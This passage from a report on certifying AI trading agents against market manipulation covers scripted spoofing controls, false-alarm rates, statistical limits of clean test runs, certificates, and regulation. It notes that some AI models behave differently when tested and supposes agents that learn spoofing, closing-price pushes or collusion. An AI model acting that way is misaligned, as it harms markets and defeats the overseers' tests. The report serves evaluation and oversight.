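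Igor Oystacher and his firm, 3Red Trading, settled a CFTC case for $2.5 million in 2016. According to the CFTC, he placed large orders at or near the best price, behind other traders' orders so that his were unlikely to fill. Once others had joined him, he cancelled all his orders and almost simultaneously traded against theirs. The simple alert rule in the previous section would miss this pattern because it looks for a trade followed by a cancellation, and here the cancellation comes first. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* describes a related difficulty, that a spoofer need not place the genuine and false orders at the same time.

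To use a case, the tester can follow these steps:

1. Write the trigger, the distance from the best price and the cancellation rule as a script.
2. Convert order sizes into multiples of the shares waiting in the book, since 200 contracts mean something different in a market ten times as deep.
3. Run the script in the same scenarios as the agent, with varied sizes and delays.
4. Apply the pass criterion without telling reviewers which logs are controls.
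5. Record how many runs the test catches, and separately how many made a profit.

If the test catches 46 of 50 runs, its detection rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. Running the same script 500 times would narrow the interval but wouldn't test any other kind of manipulation. The tester should therefore report a separate rate for each case. An overall rate of 90% could mean the test catches every imitation of Coscia and Sarao but only 70% of the Oystacher imitations, or that it misses 10% of each.

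The controls must also cover the moments when the agent might misbehave. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) planted 48 leaks to test a check for a different fault, backtests that leak future information to the agent. The check caught all 48 when it examined the days on which the agent made decisions, but when it examined fixed dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. Similarly, a control that spoofs only at noon doesn't show that the test would catch an agent that spoofs in the last minute before the close.

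A reconstruction is incomplete because court records give examples and totals, not every message, and don't include the orders other traders would have sent without the false ones. Markets were also slower in 2010 than they are now. Because the script has no intent, the test can show that the detector catches the pattern, but not that it can tell an intended cancellation from a change of mind. The detection rate is probably lower for manipulators who haven't been caught.

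Adding false orders to recorded data takes less work. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) validated a detector this way, inserting spoofing and layering orders into an hour of trading in the cryptocurrency LUNA. This tests the criterion for manipulation, but not whether the simulator matches the live market.

### Negative controls from honest market makers

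A negative control is a trader known to be lawful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its runs that the test flags as manipulation. The best negative controls are traders who often cancel their orders, and they are easy to find. In Noble and colleagues' study of Pfizer shares, new orders and cancellations made up about 97% of all events, and trades about 2%.

In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) placed 232,897 real orders of the smallest allowed size at the best bid or offer in a bitcoin derivative on Binance over one week. They cancelled an order only if the price moved and the order was no longer at the best price. This cancellation rule has an obvious lawful reason and doesn't depend on a trade on the other side. A criterion that flags this trading as manipulation is probably only counting cancellations.

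That control is too easy on its own, because its tiny orders could hardly mislead anyone. The tester also needs a market maker with large quotes, one that cancels whenever a related future moves, and one that withdraws in a crash. If the test fails 6 of 200 such runs, the false-alarm rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The tester should again report each type separately, since all six failures may come from the market maker that withdraws in a crash.

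### Live prices without live orders

The safest way to compare simulated results with the real market is shadow running, in which the agent receives live data and chooses its orders, but the firm records them instead of sending them. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) similarly streams current data to language-model agents that manage portfolios. Live data rules out look-ahead bias, and the firm can compare the mix of orders with what the agent sent in simulation. If the agent cancelled 70% of its large bids in the simulator and 95% on live data, something in the real order book is triggering behavior that the simulated book did not.

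A shadow run, like a historical replay, can't show how other traders would react, so it is a weak test of an agent that is still learning.

Some exchanges and software firms offer paper trading, in which a simulator accepts the agent's orders and fills them with pretend money. *Market Simulation under Adverse Selection* (2024) says that one such simulator can often match real results for fairly small orders. But matching a simulator isn't the same as matching the market. *The Negative Drift of a Limit Order Fill* (2024) judged three rules for filling backtest orders by how closely they matched a simulator running on live prices. If that simulator filled orders too generously, the best-scoring rule would too.

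### Small live trials

In a small live trial, the firm places real orders and sees what happens to them. Albers and colleagues found that about half of their orders filled when the bid and offer were one price step apart and equal numbers were waiting on each side. They cite a study of other traders' orders in the same situation, in which the rate was below 2%. The rates differ because those traders often cancelled for reasons of their own. A simulator that took its fill rates from recorded orders would show bids at the best price almost never trading, which would make spoofing there look safer than it is.

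The tester can group the trial's orders by the simulator's predicted fill probability and compare each group's prediction with the share that filled. If the simulator predicted 50% for 1,000 orders and 430 filled, its estimate is too high, because chance would rarely produce a shortfall of 70 from the expected 500. Orders at the best price need to be compared separately from those at worse prices.

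A small trial is a weaker test for manipulation. Suppose the firm limits the agent to 100 shares an order, in a book with 1,200 on each side. A false bid for 100 raises the share of bids from 50% to 52%, so traders who react at 60% ignore it. The agent has nothing to gain from spoofing, so it trades honestly. With a limit of 2,000 shares, it could place the false bid from the earlier example. A small trial also can't test the assumption that small orders have negligible lasting impact on the price, which Ardaiz and colleagues call a common simplification. Firms should raise the limit in steps, comparing impact and fills with the simulator's predictions before each increase.

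### How far backtests and live results differ

The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who tested 32 trading methods on ten large cryptocurrencies. They backtested all of them on 2025 data, moved 14 to paper trading at the exchange OKX in June 2026, and traded four of them with real money from 24 August to 21 September. The table compares these four methods' returns over those four weeks in each setting. The first three use machine learning to predict prices, and the fourth uses a language model.

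| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |
| Holding bitcoin | 11.63% | 11.63% | 11.63% |

On average, the real-money return differed from the paper-trading return by 2.9 percentage points and from the backtest return by 3.2, so paper trading was only slightly closer. For the language model, the backtest was closer. The average difference between the intended and actual price was about six times as large with real money (1.86 per thousand) as in paper trading (0.31 per thousand). These units are from the study's tables; its text gives the same numbers as percentages.

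Over the whole paper-trading period, 10 of the 14 methods did better in paper trading than in a backtest of the same dates, so backtests weren't always too optimistic. Longer delays and worse prices didn't explain which methods had the largest gaps. Changes in the market mattered more. All eight machine-learning methods that reached paper trading had made money in the 2025 backtest, but only two made money in paper trading. The remaining six of the 14 methods had all lost money in the 2025 backtest, and all made money in paper trading.

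Four methods over four weeks is a tiny sample. Yu and colleagues also chose the methods for their strong paper results, which were probably partly luck, so some decline was to be expected. Chance matters particularly for language models. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, though over much longer periods. A tester who compares one simulated run with one live run may be measuring that randomness rather than the gap between the simulation and the live market.

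Other evidence is mixed. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model agents can trade profitably in real time and often beat a buy-and-hold strategy, but that no agent or model was consistently best. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of such agents and found that none fully reported its trading costs, the timing of its information or what the model might remember. They also cite a reproduction of one well-known system whose Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs.

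None of this measures manipulation. The programs that Yu and colleagues tested sent only orders meant to trade at once, so they couldn't have spoofed. Evidence from large firms may be slow to arrive, because generative AI isn't currently understood to be in direct trading use, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry standards body FMSB.

### Models that notice a test

All of these comparisons assume that the agent behaves the same way in the simulator as it would in the market. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given in June 2026, Breeden (2026) mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real-life scenarios. This was a general remark about overseeing AI, not a finding about trading agents, but a trading agent that runs on a language model might notice signs of a simulation, such as a round starting balance, made-up share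 names or a day without news.

Replacing share names with aliases, so that a model can't rely on its memory of the period, may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Wang's benchmark runs each period twice with the same seed, once with real names and once with aliases such as S01, to measure how much the names change the model's decisions. A tester could do the same with every other clue that might reveal the simulation, then compare the agent's order patterns in the simulator with those in a shadow run on the live feed. A poor simulator could also cause a large difference, so the tester should first check that an ordinary scripted trader behaves similarly in both.

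### Events that void a result

A result covers one agent in one market. European rules treat retraining as a possible reason to test again. The firm should decide before deployment which changes would invalidate a pass.

| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent's decisions | Comparison with the tested copy, then the full test if they differ |
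| New instrument | Depth, price steps, who else trades | Fitting the simulator, the controls and the full test |
| Larger size | What manipulation earns | Impact check, scenarios and search at the new size |
| Changed market structure | Matching rules, delays, trading pauses, other traders | Controls and comparison with new market data |

A firm may not know that its model has changed. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) calls it version drift when a provider's update alters a previously stable workflow. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) recommends fixing the exact model version where possible and rerunning the tests after any change. A trading firm could also replay the same 1,000 recorded situations every morning and stop the agent if its answers match its earlier ones less often than usual. An agent that learns from live trading changes its policy constantly,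 so the firm needs to limit how far the policy may move from the tested version.

A change in contract size is the easiest to overlook because the code stays the same. In the earlier example of a normal trading day, an agent with a contract on 5,000 shares lost $64 by pushing up the closing price. With a contract on 10,000 shares, the same push would earn $36. The agent could therefore pass the test honestly with the smaller contract and still push up the closing price with the larger one.

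## Working out what a pass shows

Suppose a trading agent has run for 1,000 simulated days without the tester finding any manipulation, and nothing has changed since that would void the result. Even an agent that sometimes manipulates could produce that record by luck. The tester can calculate how often an agent could manipulate and still have a reasonable chance of passing.

### The rule of three

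If the agent manipulates on a fraction p of days, and each day is independent of the others, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a rate of 6%.

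After 1,000 clean days, the upper confidence limit on how often the agent manipulates is 0.3% of days. An agent that manipulates at that rate has a 53% chance of doing so at least once in a trading year of about 250 days.

| Clean days | Upper limit on the daily rate | Chance of at least one episode in 250 days, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 7% |
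| 75,000 | 0.004% | 1% |

The last row represents 300 years of trading.

"95% confidence" means that an agent above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method of certifying AI systems for regulators, notes that the true failure rate can always exceed the certified one, and that legal frameworks have to allow for this.

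The number of clean runs needed depends on the failure rate being ruled out. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean episodes are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a reinforcement-learning policy fails less than 5% of the time. If one episode fails, the requirement rises to 77. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) finds that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs. It suggests proving mathematically that most of a program is correct and sampling only the rest.

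Similarly, a trading firm could use a hard control that lets the agent leave resting orders in the book on only one day in ten. The agent could then spoof on at most 25 days a year, and about 7,500 clean test days with resting orders allowed would bring the upper bound on the yearly chance of spoofing down to 1%. Reaching the same bound for manipulation with genuine trades, such as banging the close, would still take 75,000 clean days.

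### Why 1,000 runs can count as 300

The rule of three assumes independent days, but a tester might produce 1,000 simulated days by running 40 recorded days with 25 random seeds each. An agent that behaves well in one version of a day will probably behave well in the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this with the design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics:

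D = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

m is the number of runs in each group, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With 25 runs a group and a correlation of 0.1, D is 3.4, so 1,000 runs are worth about 294 independent ones. The limit rises to 1% a day, and the chance of at least one episode in a year rises to 92%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a statistical model of the correlation.

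The tester also has to count only independent trials. An agent that sends 10,000 orders a day has not completed ten million trials in 1,000 days, because its orders depend on each other. For the same reason, Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial when testers adapt each attempt to the last one. A search for the market conditions most likely to make an agent manipulate also adapts each run to earlier ones, so 5,000 clean runs from such a search don't give a limit of 3/5,000.

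Runs can also share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single hidden factor decides whether an AI agent succeeds at every step of a task. If the factor is present 10% of the time, the agent appears to have a 10% chance of success at each step. Assuming the steps are independent would give a 1% chance of completing two steps, when the real chance is 10%. In a market test, the hidden factor might be a simulator setting. If the agent would manipulate wherever price impact fades slowly, but every run uses fast fading, 100,000 clean runs provide no more evidence about how it behaves under slow fading than one does.

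Two other mistakes make the limit look lower than it is. First, the pass criterion may miss some manipulation. If it detects only 60% of the days on which the agent manipulates, 1,000 clean days give a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.3%, and the chance of manipulation within a year rises from 53% to 71%. Second, the firm may have retrained the agent and tested several versions. A version that manipulates on 0.3% of days has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-day test. If the firm tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The firm should report how many versions failed before the one that passed.

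### A limit for the simulator only

All these limits apply to simulated days. Kaur explains that a clean result under one set of conditions places no limit on what happens under another, unless the tester assumes some link between them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make such an assumption, which they call the transport assumption, and note that the test does not check it.

The tester can at least state the assumption as a number. Let u be the share of live days that are unlike anything in the simulator, and suppose the agent behaves on all other days as it did in the test. Then

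live rate ≤ simulated rate + u

If u is 2%, the limit is 2.3% after 1,000 clean days and still just over 2% after 75,000. Once a test is reasonably long, therefore, making the simulator more realistic helps far more than running it for longer. Nobody can measure u exactly, but running the agent on live data without sending its orders gives some idea of it.

An agent that remembers its earlier attempts is riskier than one that starts afresh. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an AI agent that has failed all ten test attempts at each of four steps in a dangerous task. They calculate how many live attempts it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress.

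Spoofing can also take several steps to learn. The agent has to find out that a large bid moves the price, that it can sell at the higher price, and that it can cancel the bid before anyone fills it. A language-model agent that keeps notes between days could work this out over several weeks, but without them it would have to do so in one day. If the tester reset the agent before each run, a pass is much weaker evidence about the same agent when it keeps notes.

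### The chance that a passing agent manipulates

The rule of three ignores what the tester knew about the agent before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should use such knowledge when an event has not yet happened, and that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. Bayes' rule combines this knowledge with the quality of the test. If b is the chance beforehand that the agent is a manipulator, d the share of manipulators the test catches, and f the share of honest agents it wrongly fails, then

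P(manipulator | pass) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to 1,000 agents, of which 100 are manipulators. The test wrongly fails 5% of the 900 honest agents, so 855 pass.

| Share of manipulators the test catches | Manipulators that pass | Honest agents that pass | Chance that a passing agent manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
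| 92% | 8 | 855 | 0.9% |

The first row could describe a historical replay used to look for spoofing. This test fails manipulators and honest agents equally often, so the chance that an agent is a manipulator stays at 10% whether it passes or fails. In Kaur's terms, the evidence comes from the gap between the two failure rates. A test that catches 90% of manipulators but also fails 85% of honest agents is therefore poor.

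The 10% is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of trading agents would manipulate. If half of them would, an agent that passes the test that catches 60% of manipulators still has a 30% chance of being one. A firm could replace the guess with an estimate from its retraining runs. If 3 of 20 retrained copies of the design became manipulators in a realistic market, 15% would be easier to defend than 10%.

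The detection rate also depends on how often the agent manipulates. A manipulator that acts on 1 day in 10,000, perhaps only in a crash, has about a 90% chance of not manipulating in 1,000 ordinary days. Even a perfect criterion would catch such agents only 9.5% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance that an agent is a manipulator from 10% to 9.6%.

A second pass helps only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. If the two tests' errors are independent, passing both lowers the chance that the agent is a manipulator from 4.5% to 1.9%. Rerunning the same simulator with the same criterion will mostly miss the same manipulators.

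Kaur derives the highest acceptable chance that an agent is a manipulator from the ratio between the cost of releasing an unsafe system and the cost of an unnecessary delay. If releasing a manipulator is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, the firm should deploy only when the odds that the agent is a manipulator are at most 1 to 100. After an agent passes the test that catches 60% of manipulators, the odds are 40 to 855, or about 1 to 21, so the firm should wait. To meet the threshold with the same prior and false-alarm rate, the test would have to catch at least 91.5% of manipulators.

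### What a certificate can honestly state

Trading venues already collect certificates about disorderly trading from their members, and these are mostly brief. MEFF, the Spanish derivatives exchange, has members certify on its *Algorithm Test Certification* that their algorithms "have passed the tests specified for the purpose". TP ICAP (2023), which runs trading venues, has members certify that they "test and monitor" their algorithms to prevent disorderly trading. CME Group's *Algorithmic Trading Annual Certification Form* requires an authorized signature and renewal at least once a year.

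FIX Trading Community's *EP292*, an extension to the messages firms and exchanges send each other, lets firms send a venue their test results as a certificate. Each certificate covers one algorithm, and a named person must approve it. According to A-Team Insight's *Algo Certification in Electronic Financial Markets under MiFID II*, the format also has optional fields for measurements, so a firm can show how close it came to failing.

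A certificate for manipulation could use the same format but would need to include more. The middle column of this table gives the strongest wording a pass could support for a hypothetical agent, using illustrative numbers.

| Item | Wording a pass can support | Wording it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2, with this prompt and these settings, passed. Three earlier versions failed. | Our trading agent passed. |
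| Instruments and size | One share on one exchange, in orders of up to 2,000 shares, with no related derivatives. | The agent is approved for share trading. |
| Scenarios | Markets with at least 120 shares waiting on each side, including the attached list of crashes. | The agent is safe in all market conditions. |
| Criterion | Reviewers looked for orders that the agent placed with a plan to cancel, and for attempts to move the closing price. | The agent complies with market abuse law. |
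| Result | They found none in 1,000 independent simulated days, which limits the rate to about 0.3% of such days at 95% confidence. | The agent does not manipulate. |
| Detection rate | The same test caught 46 of 50 runs of one known spoofing program, and wrongly failed 6 of 200 runs by honest market makers. | The test would have detected manipulation. |
| Expiry | Valid for six months, or until the agent, its limits or the market's rules change. | Certified. |

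The detection rate may be the most useful line, because without it a reader can't tell a demanding test from one that almost any agent would pass. The version line is the easiest to get wrong, particularly for a language-model agent, because the provider may update the model without telling the firm.

Kaur recounts how drug regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require preregistered trials large enough to support the claim. AI developers are further behind. In a preliminary review of nine of their published safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none that reported how correlated the trials were.

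Safety cases, which automated-driving regulators now use, can support a broader claim than a test certificate because they combine several kinds of evidence. A firm could argue that its agent is acceptable because it passed the test, order limits restrict the harm it can do, and live surveillance would soon catch any manipulation. If a pass leaves a 4.5% chance that the agent manipulates, and surveillance catches 80% of manipulators, the chance that it manipulates undetected is 0.9%.

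But this multiplication works only if the two checks miss different manipulators. If the tester used the firm's surveillance software as the pass criterion, the software has already missed any manipulator that passed, and the chance could stay close to 4.5%. A safety case therefore has to explain why its pieces of evidence would not all fail together. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its evidence could jointly provide, but doubts whether this idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

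### How much legal weight a pass should carry

A regulator could give a pass no weight. European law defines manipulation mainly by its effects, and a misleading order is just as misleading if the agent that placed it has passed a test. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, points out that the EU's AI Act accepts some remaining risk in high-risk systems, but market abuse law has no concept of an acceptable risk of manipulation and punishes even attempts. A certificate showing manipulation on at most 0.3% of days would therefore describe a rate the law doesn't permit. The UK's FCA also requires firms to prevent abuse through their trading systems, and to monitor those systems as well as test them. But if a pass counted for nothing, firms would have little reason to build a better test than the rules require.

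A pass could instead count as evidence of diligence, which a regulator would consider when deciding whether to bring a case or how large a fine to seek. Such evidence matters most where the offence depends on intent. Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues that US securities law often assumes an identifiable human with intent, and that agentic AI may make such a person hard to find. A documented search for manipulation is reasonable evidence that nobody at the firm wanted the agent to spoof.

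The main objection is that a firm could get this credit with little effort. The regulator can address this by checking the test's detection rate. A firm whose test caught 46 of 50 known spoofers has made a real effort, while a firm that ran a replay has shown little more than that it ran some software.

A presumption of compliance would go further, because the regulator would have to prove that the certified agent had manipulated or that the test was inadequate. EU product law uses this approach. Under the AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a high-risk system built to an official harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Firms would gain predictability and a reason to invest in good simulators. But the burden of proof would fall on the regulator, which has less information than the firm that holds the agent, the simulator and the logs. Azzutti writes that firms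 can show compliance through self-assessment and that supervisors play no significant role in testing trading algorithms, so the presumption would rest on the firm's assessment of its own test.

The European Union's rules for trading venues accept dummy instruments as sufficient, so a venue has no legal reason to build the realistic simulator that the same rules describe.

The number of manipulators that pass is a reason not to grant a safe harbour, under which a firm would not be liable for manipulation by an agent that had passed. Supporters could argue that punishing a careful firm for conduct it couldn't foresee only discourages useful agents. But a safe harbour would also protect the owners of the 40 manipulators among the 895 agents that pass the test with a 60% detection rate. With the test that catches 5%, it would protect the owners of 95 manipulators. Firms would have a reason to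 choose the weaker test, because passing it gives the same protection and fewer of their agents would fail.

No regulator appears to have proposed a safe harbour for simulated tests of manipulation. The closest proposals are in the US Congress. The House Financial Services Committee passed the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act on 24 June 2026, and the Senate's version of the Clarity Act, a bill on digital assets, includes a companion measure headed "AI innovation labs". According to *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026) by Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns against the bills, firms could apply for waivers from supervision and enforcement and propose their own alternatives, and regulators would have to approve almost all of them. If that is right, a firm could presumably offer a simulated test as its alternative to ordinary supervision.

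Other members of Congress are asking whether existing law is enough. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports that eight House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman in June about brokers that let AI agents trade for retail customers. According to the summary in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Hall would prefer Congress to act promptly rather than leave the SEC to work out the rules through trial-and-error enforcement. For now, the legal effect of a pass in the US would depend on how an enforcement agency or court treated it. Exchanges avoid the question, and Euronext (2025) says its testing policy is not a legal interpretation and that firms should take independent advice.

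### When a certificate makes people less careful

A certificate can do harm if people monitor the certified agent less closely. Suppose live surveillance normally catches 80% of the manipulators among the same 1,000 agents within a month.

| Situation | Manipulators that start trading | Share that surveillance catches | Manipulators still trading after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 80% | 20 |
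| Test catches 60%, surveillance unchanged | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| Test catches 60%, staff relax | 40 | 40% | 24 |

In the last row, the firm removes 60 manipulators before deployment but still ends up with more of them in the market than if it had run no test. In this example, the test stops being worthwhile once surveillance catches fewer than half of the manipulators.

Evidence that this happens in trading is mostly anecdotal. In the A-Team Insight interview, Nick Idelson, whose firm is in the testing business, says that many venues have accepted a ticked box on their websites as a certificate against disorderly trading, even though the rules require firms to explain their tests. A venue whose members have all ticked the box may believe their algorithms are safer than they are.

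Idelson claims too much for testing when he says that proper tests could have "entirely prevented" the flash crash of May 2022, which began when a Citigroup trader mistyped an order. A good test might have led the bank to change the algorithm that sold the shares, but it wouldn't have prevented the typing error or fixed the controls that let through $189 billion of the mistaken order.

A firm can guard against becoming less careful after a pass by setting its level of live surveillance before it sees the test result, and by regularly adding simulated spoofing to the alerts its compliance staff review. If the staff catch fewer of these after the agent is certified, the drop shows how much less careful they have become. Supervisors could guard against the same problem by inspecting certified and uncertified agents equally often for the first year, which would also produce the first real data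 on how often certified agents go on to manipulate.

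## Deciding who builds and runs the simulator

A regulator can't learn much from a detection rate if the firm that reports it also wrote the simulator, the scripted spoofer and the pass criterion. That is the usual arrangement today, since most of the firms in the FCA's review tested their algorithms in simulators they had built. Instead, an exchange could run a test market for its members, a supervisor could maintain a reference simulator that every firm has to use, or an accredited testing company could run the test for a fee.

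| | Firm's own simulator | Exchange test market | Supervisor's reference simulator | Accredited tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Poor, since every firm's market differs | Good within one exchange | Good | Good if all testers use the same simulator and controls |
| Order data with trader identities | The firm's own orders only | Every order on that exchange | Orders from several venues | None, unless an exchange or supervisor shares it |
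| Conflict of interest | The firm wants to deploy the agent | The exchange earns fees from the agent's trading | The supervisor may not want to admit that its test failed | The tester wants repeat business |
| Cost for a small firm | High | Low | Low, if larger firms or taxpayers pay | A fee for every version |
| Confidentiality | The agent never leaves the firm | The exchange sees its orders | The supervisor sees its orders | A company that also works for rivals sees its orders |
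| Who answers for a false pass | The firm | The firm | The firm in law, the supervisor in public | The firm, which might sue the tester |

Trader identities matter because a spoofing test depends on how many traders read the order book. In anonymous data, ten bids after a large bid might come from ten traders or from one. With identities, a tester can count the traders who respond and see whether they stop after losing money. An exchange has this information for its own market. A supervisor can also see a trader who places false orders on one venue and profits on another. The supervisor couldn't give firms the identified data, but it could fit the simulator and publish only the result, for example that 8% of trading comes from participants who buy when bids exceed 60% of the book.

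A firm can keep its agent on its own computers and connect it to an outside simulator, so the operator sees only orders. This makes confidentiality easier to protect than the argument over Regulation AT's source-code repository might suggest. But over thousands of runs, those orders show how the agent reacts to almost any situation, and an operator could train a copy on them, so it matters that the operator has no trading business.

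*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied a conflict of interest like the testing company's. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Accredited testers of trading agents would need similar rules.

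Under RTS 6, a firm stays responsible for testing even if it uses somebody else's test environment. A simulator run by the supervisor would complicate this. If the supervisor cleared an agent that later spoofed, the firm could argue that it had done everything the authorities asked, and the supervisor would have to criticise its own test to win the case. A pass could then act as a safe harbour, even though no regulator has proposed one.

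### What exchange test markets reproduce

Exchanges built their test markets to check software. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) gives members and software vendors accounts for testing software, which may include trading algorithms, according to NSE's *Test Market Facility*. NSE also runs a simulated environment, but tells members they shouldn't use it to test performance because it copies only the live market's functionality, not its scale, capacity or infrastructure.

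An agent connected to such a market uses real order types and receives real rejection messages, but without realistic delays, which partly determine how risky a false bid is. The other traders may not be realistic either. If other members are testing at the same time, their programs might respond to a false bid, but the response depends on who is logged in, and nobody can rerun the same session to compare.

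Even an exchange can get its simulation wrong. OKX's paper-trading system, which Yu and colleagues used, understated the gap between intended and actual prices by a factor of about six. Exchanges are still well placed to build a good simulator, because they own the matching engine and the order data that identifies traders, but they have little commercial reason to, since nobody pays trading fees on simulated orders.

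### India's monthly test

India comes closest to requiring a simulated market. Its securities regulator, SEBI, issued guidelines in 2013 and 2014 that made firms test new or changed trading software in mock sessions. After SEBI issued a circular on algorithmic trading in April 2018, the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India (MSEI) announced a simulated market for testing software and algorithms (MSEI, *Simulated Market Environment*, 2018). Firms then asked for lighter testing rules, according to the compliance service Simpliance (2020), and in November 2020 SEBI made the mock sessions optional on any exchange that offers a suitable simulated environment.

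The circular, reproduced by the Calcutta Stock Exchange (2020) and the legal database Manupatra, sets these conditions:

- The environment is open to all members for at least two hours after the market closes, on at least two trading days a week.
- It offers data from at least one trading day, no more than a month old.
- Members with approved algorithms take part at least once a month on every exchange they belong to, even if the algorithms haven't changed. Members who use only the exchange's own trading screens are exempt.
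- Auditors check that members took part, and the exchange produces a daily log that includes the algorithms used.

The rule was still in use in mid-2026. In a notice that refers to a circular of 2 June 2026, NSE tells members they may comply by using either mock trading or the simulated environment. Separate rules cover algorithms that retail investors run through their brokers. SEBI required each broker offering this service to join a mock session by 3 January 2026 and give the exchange evidence of it, or stop taking on new clients for the service. SEBI has also consulted, in *Measures for Ease of Doing Business (EODB) for Market Infrastructure Institutions (MIIs)*, on simplifying its requirements for trading software, so the general rules may change.

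Two features of the Indian rule would suit learning agents. The test repeats every month whether or not the firm thinks its algorithm has changed, so no one has to decide what counts as a material change. The replayed trading day is also less than a month old, so a language model is unlikely to have read about it, which mostly removes the look-ahead bias of other replays.

The data are recorded, so they don't change in response to a false bid, and the auditor checks attendance at the sessions, not how the agent trades. The sample is also small. Even if exchanges examined the orders and found no manipulation in twelve monthly sessions, the agent could still be manipulating in up to 22% of sessions, at 95% confidence.

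### Central banks that simulate herds

No financial supervisor appears to run a simulator that certifies trading agents. The closest official work is at central banks and concerns herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended stress tests for shocks caused by AI. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter sent in reply on 1 April, describes work with international counterparts on simulation methods. The Bank of England wants to know when AI agents trading in financial markets might behave alike and make a stressed market worse. Breeden adds that the work could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

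BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a collaboration, made public on 4 June, between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Innovation Hub at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The partners plan to build a simulated market in which some portfolio managers run on language models and others follow fixed rules. They will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. A separate summary, also called *Project Logos*, lists a proof of concept and a report as the deliverables, and exploring interventions as an aim. At the end of June, the Bank of England's Breeden mentioned some possible interventions, including circuit breakers and kill switches that would stop trading across a market, according to The Business Times' *Bank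 of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, returned to the subject in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility even if each works as intended. The committee thought the use of such agents in systemically important functions was still limited. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the 105 full responses describe the participating firms and not the whole sector.

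A firm can't use this work to find out whether its agent manipulates markets. Suppose ten agents each manage £100 million, and each sells a tenth of its holdings when the same warning appears. Each £10 million sale is lawful, so all ten agents would pass a manipulation test, but together they sell £100 million within minutes. The central banks are studying that problem. A market of ten very different agents has no herd, but one of them may still be spoofing.

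The simulators differ too. Project Logos concerns how much of each asset a manager holds. A simulator can answer that without an order book, but then agents can't place false bids. Collusion is closer to manipulation, and *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall warned in November that trading agents might collude. To study collusion, the partners would need agents that learn from each other's trades, as the speculators did in Dou and colleagues' work.

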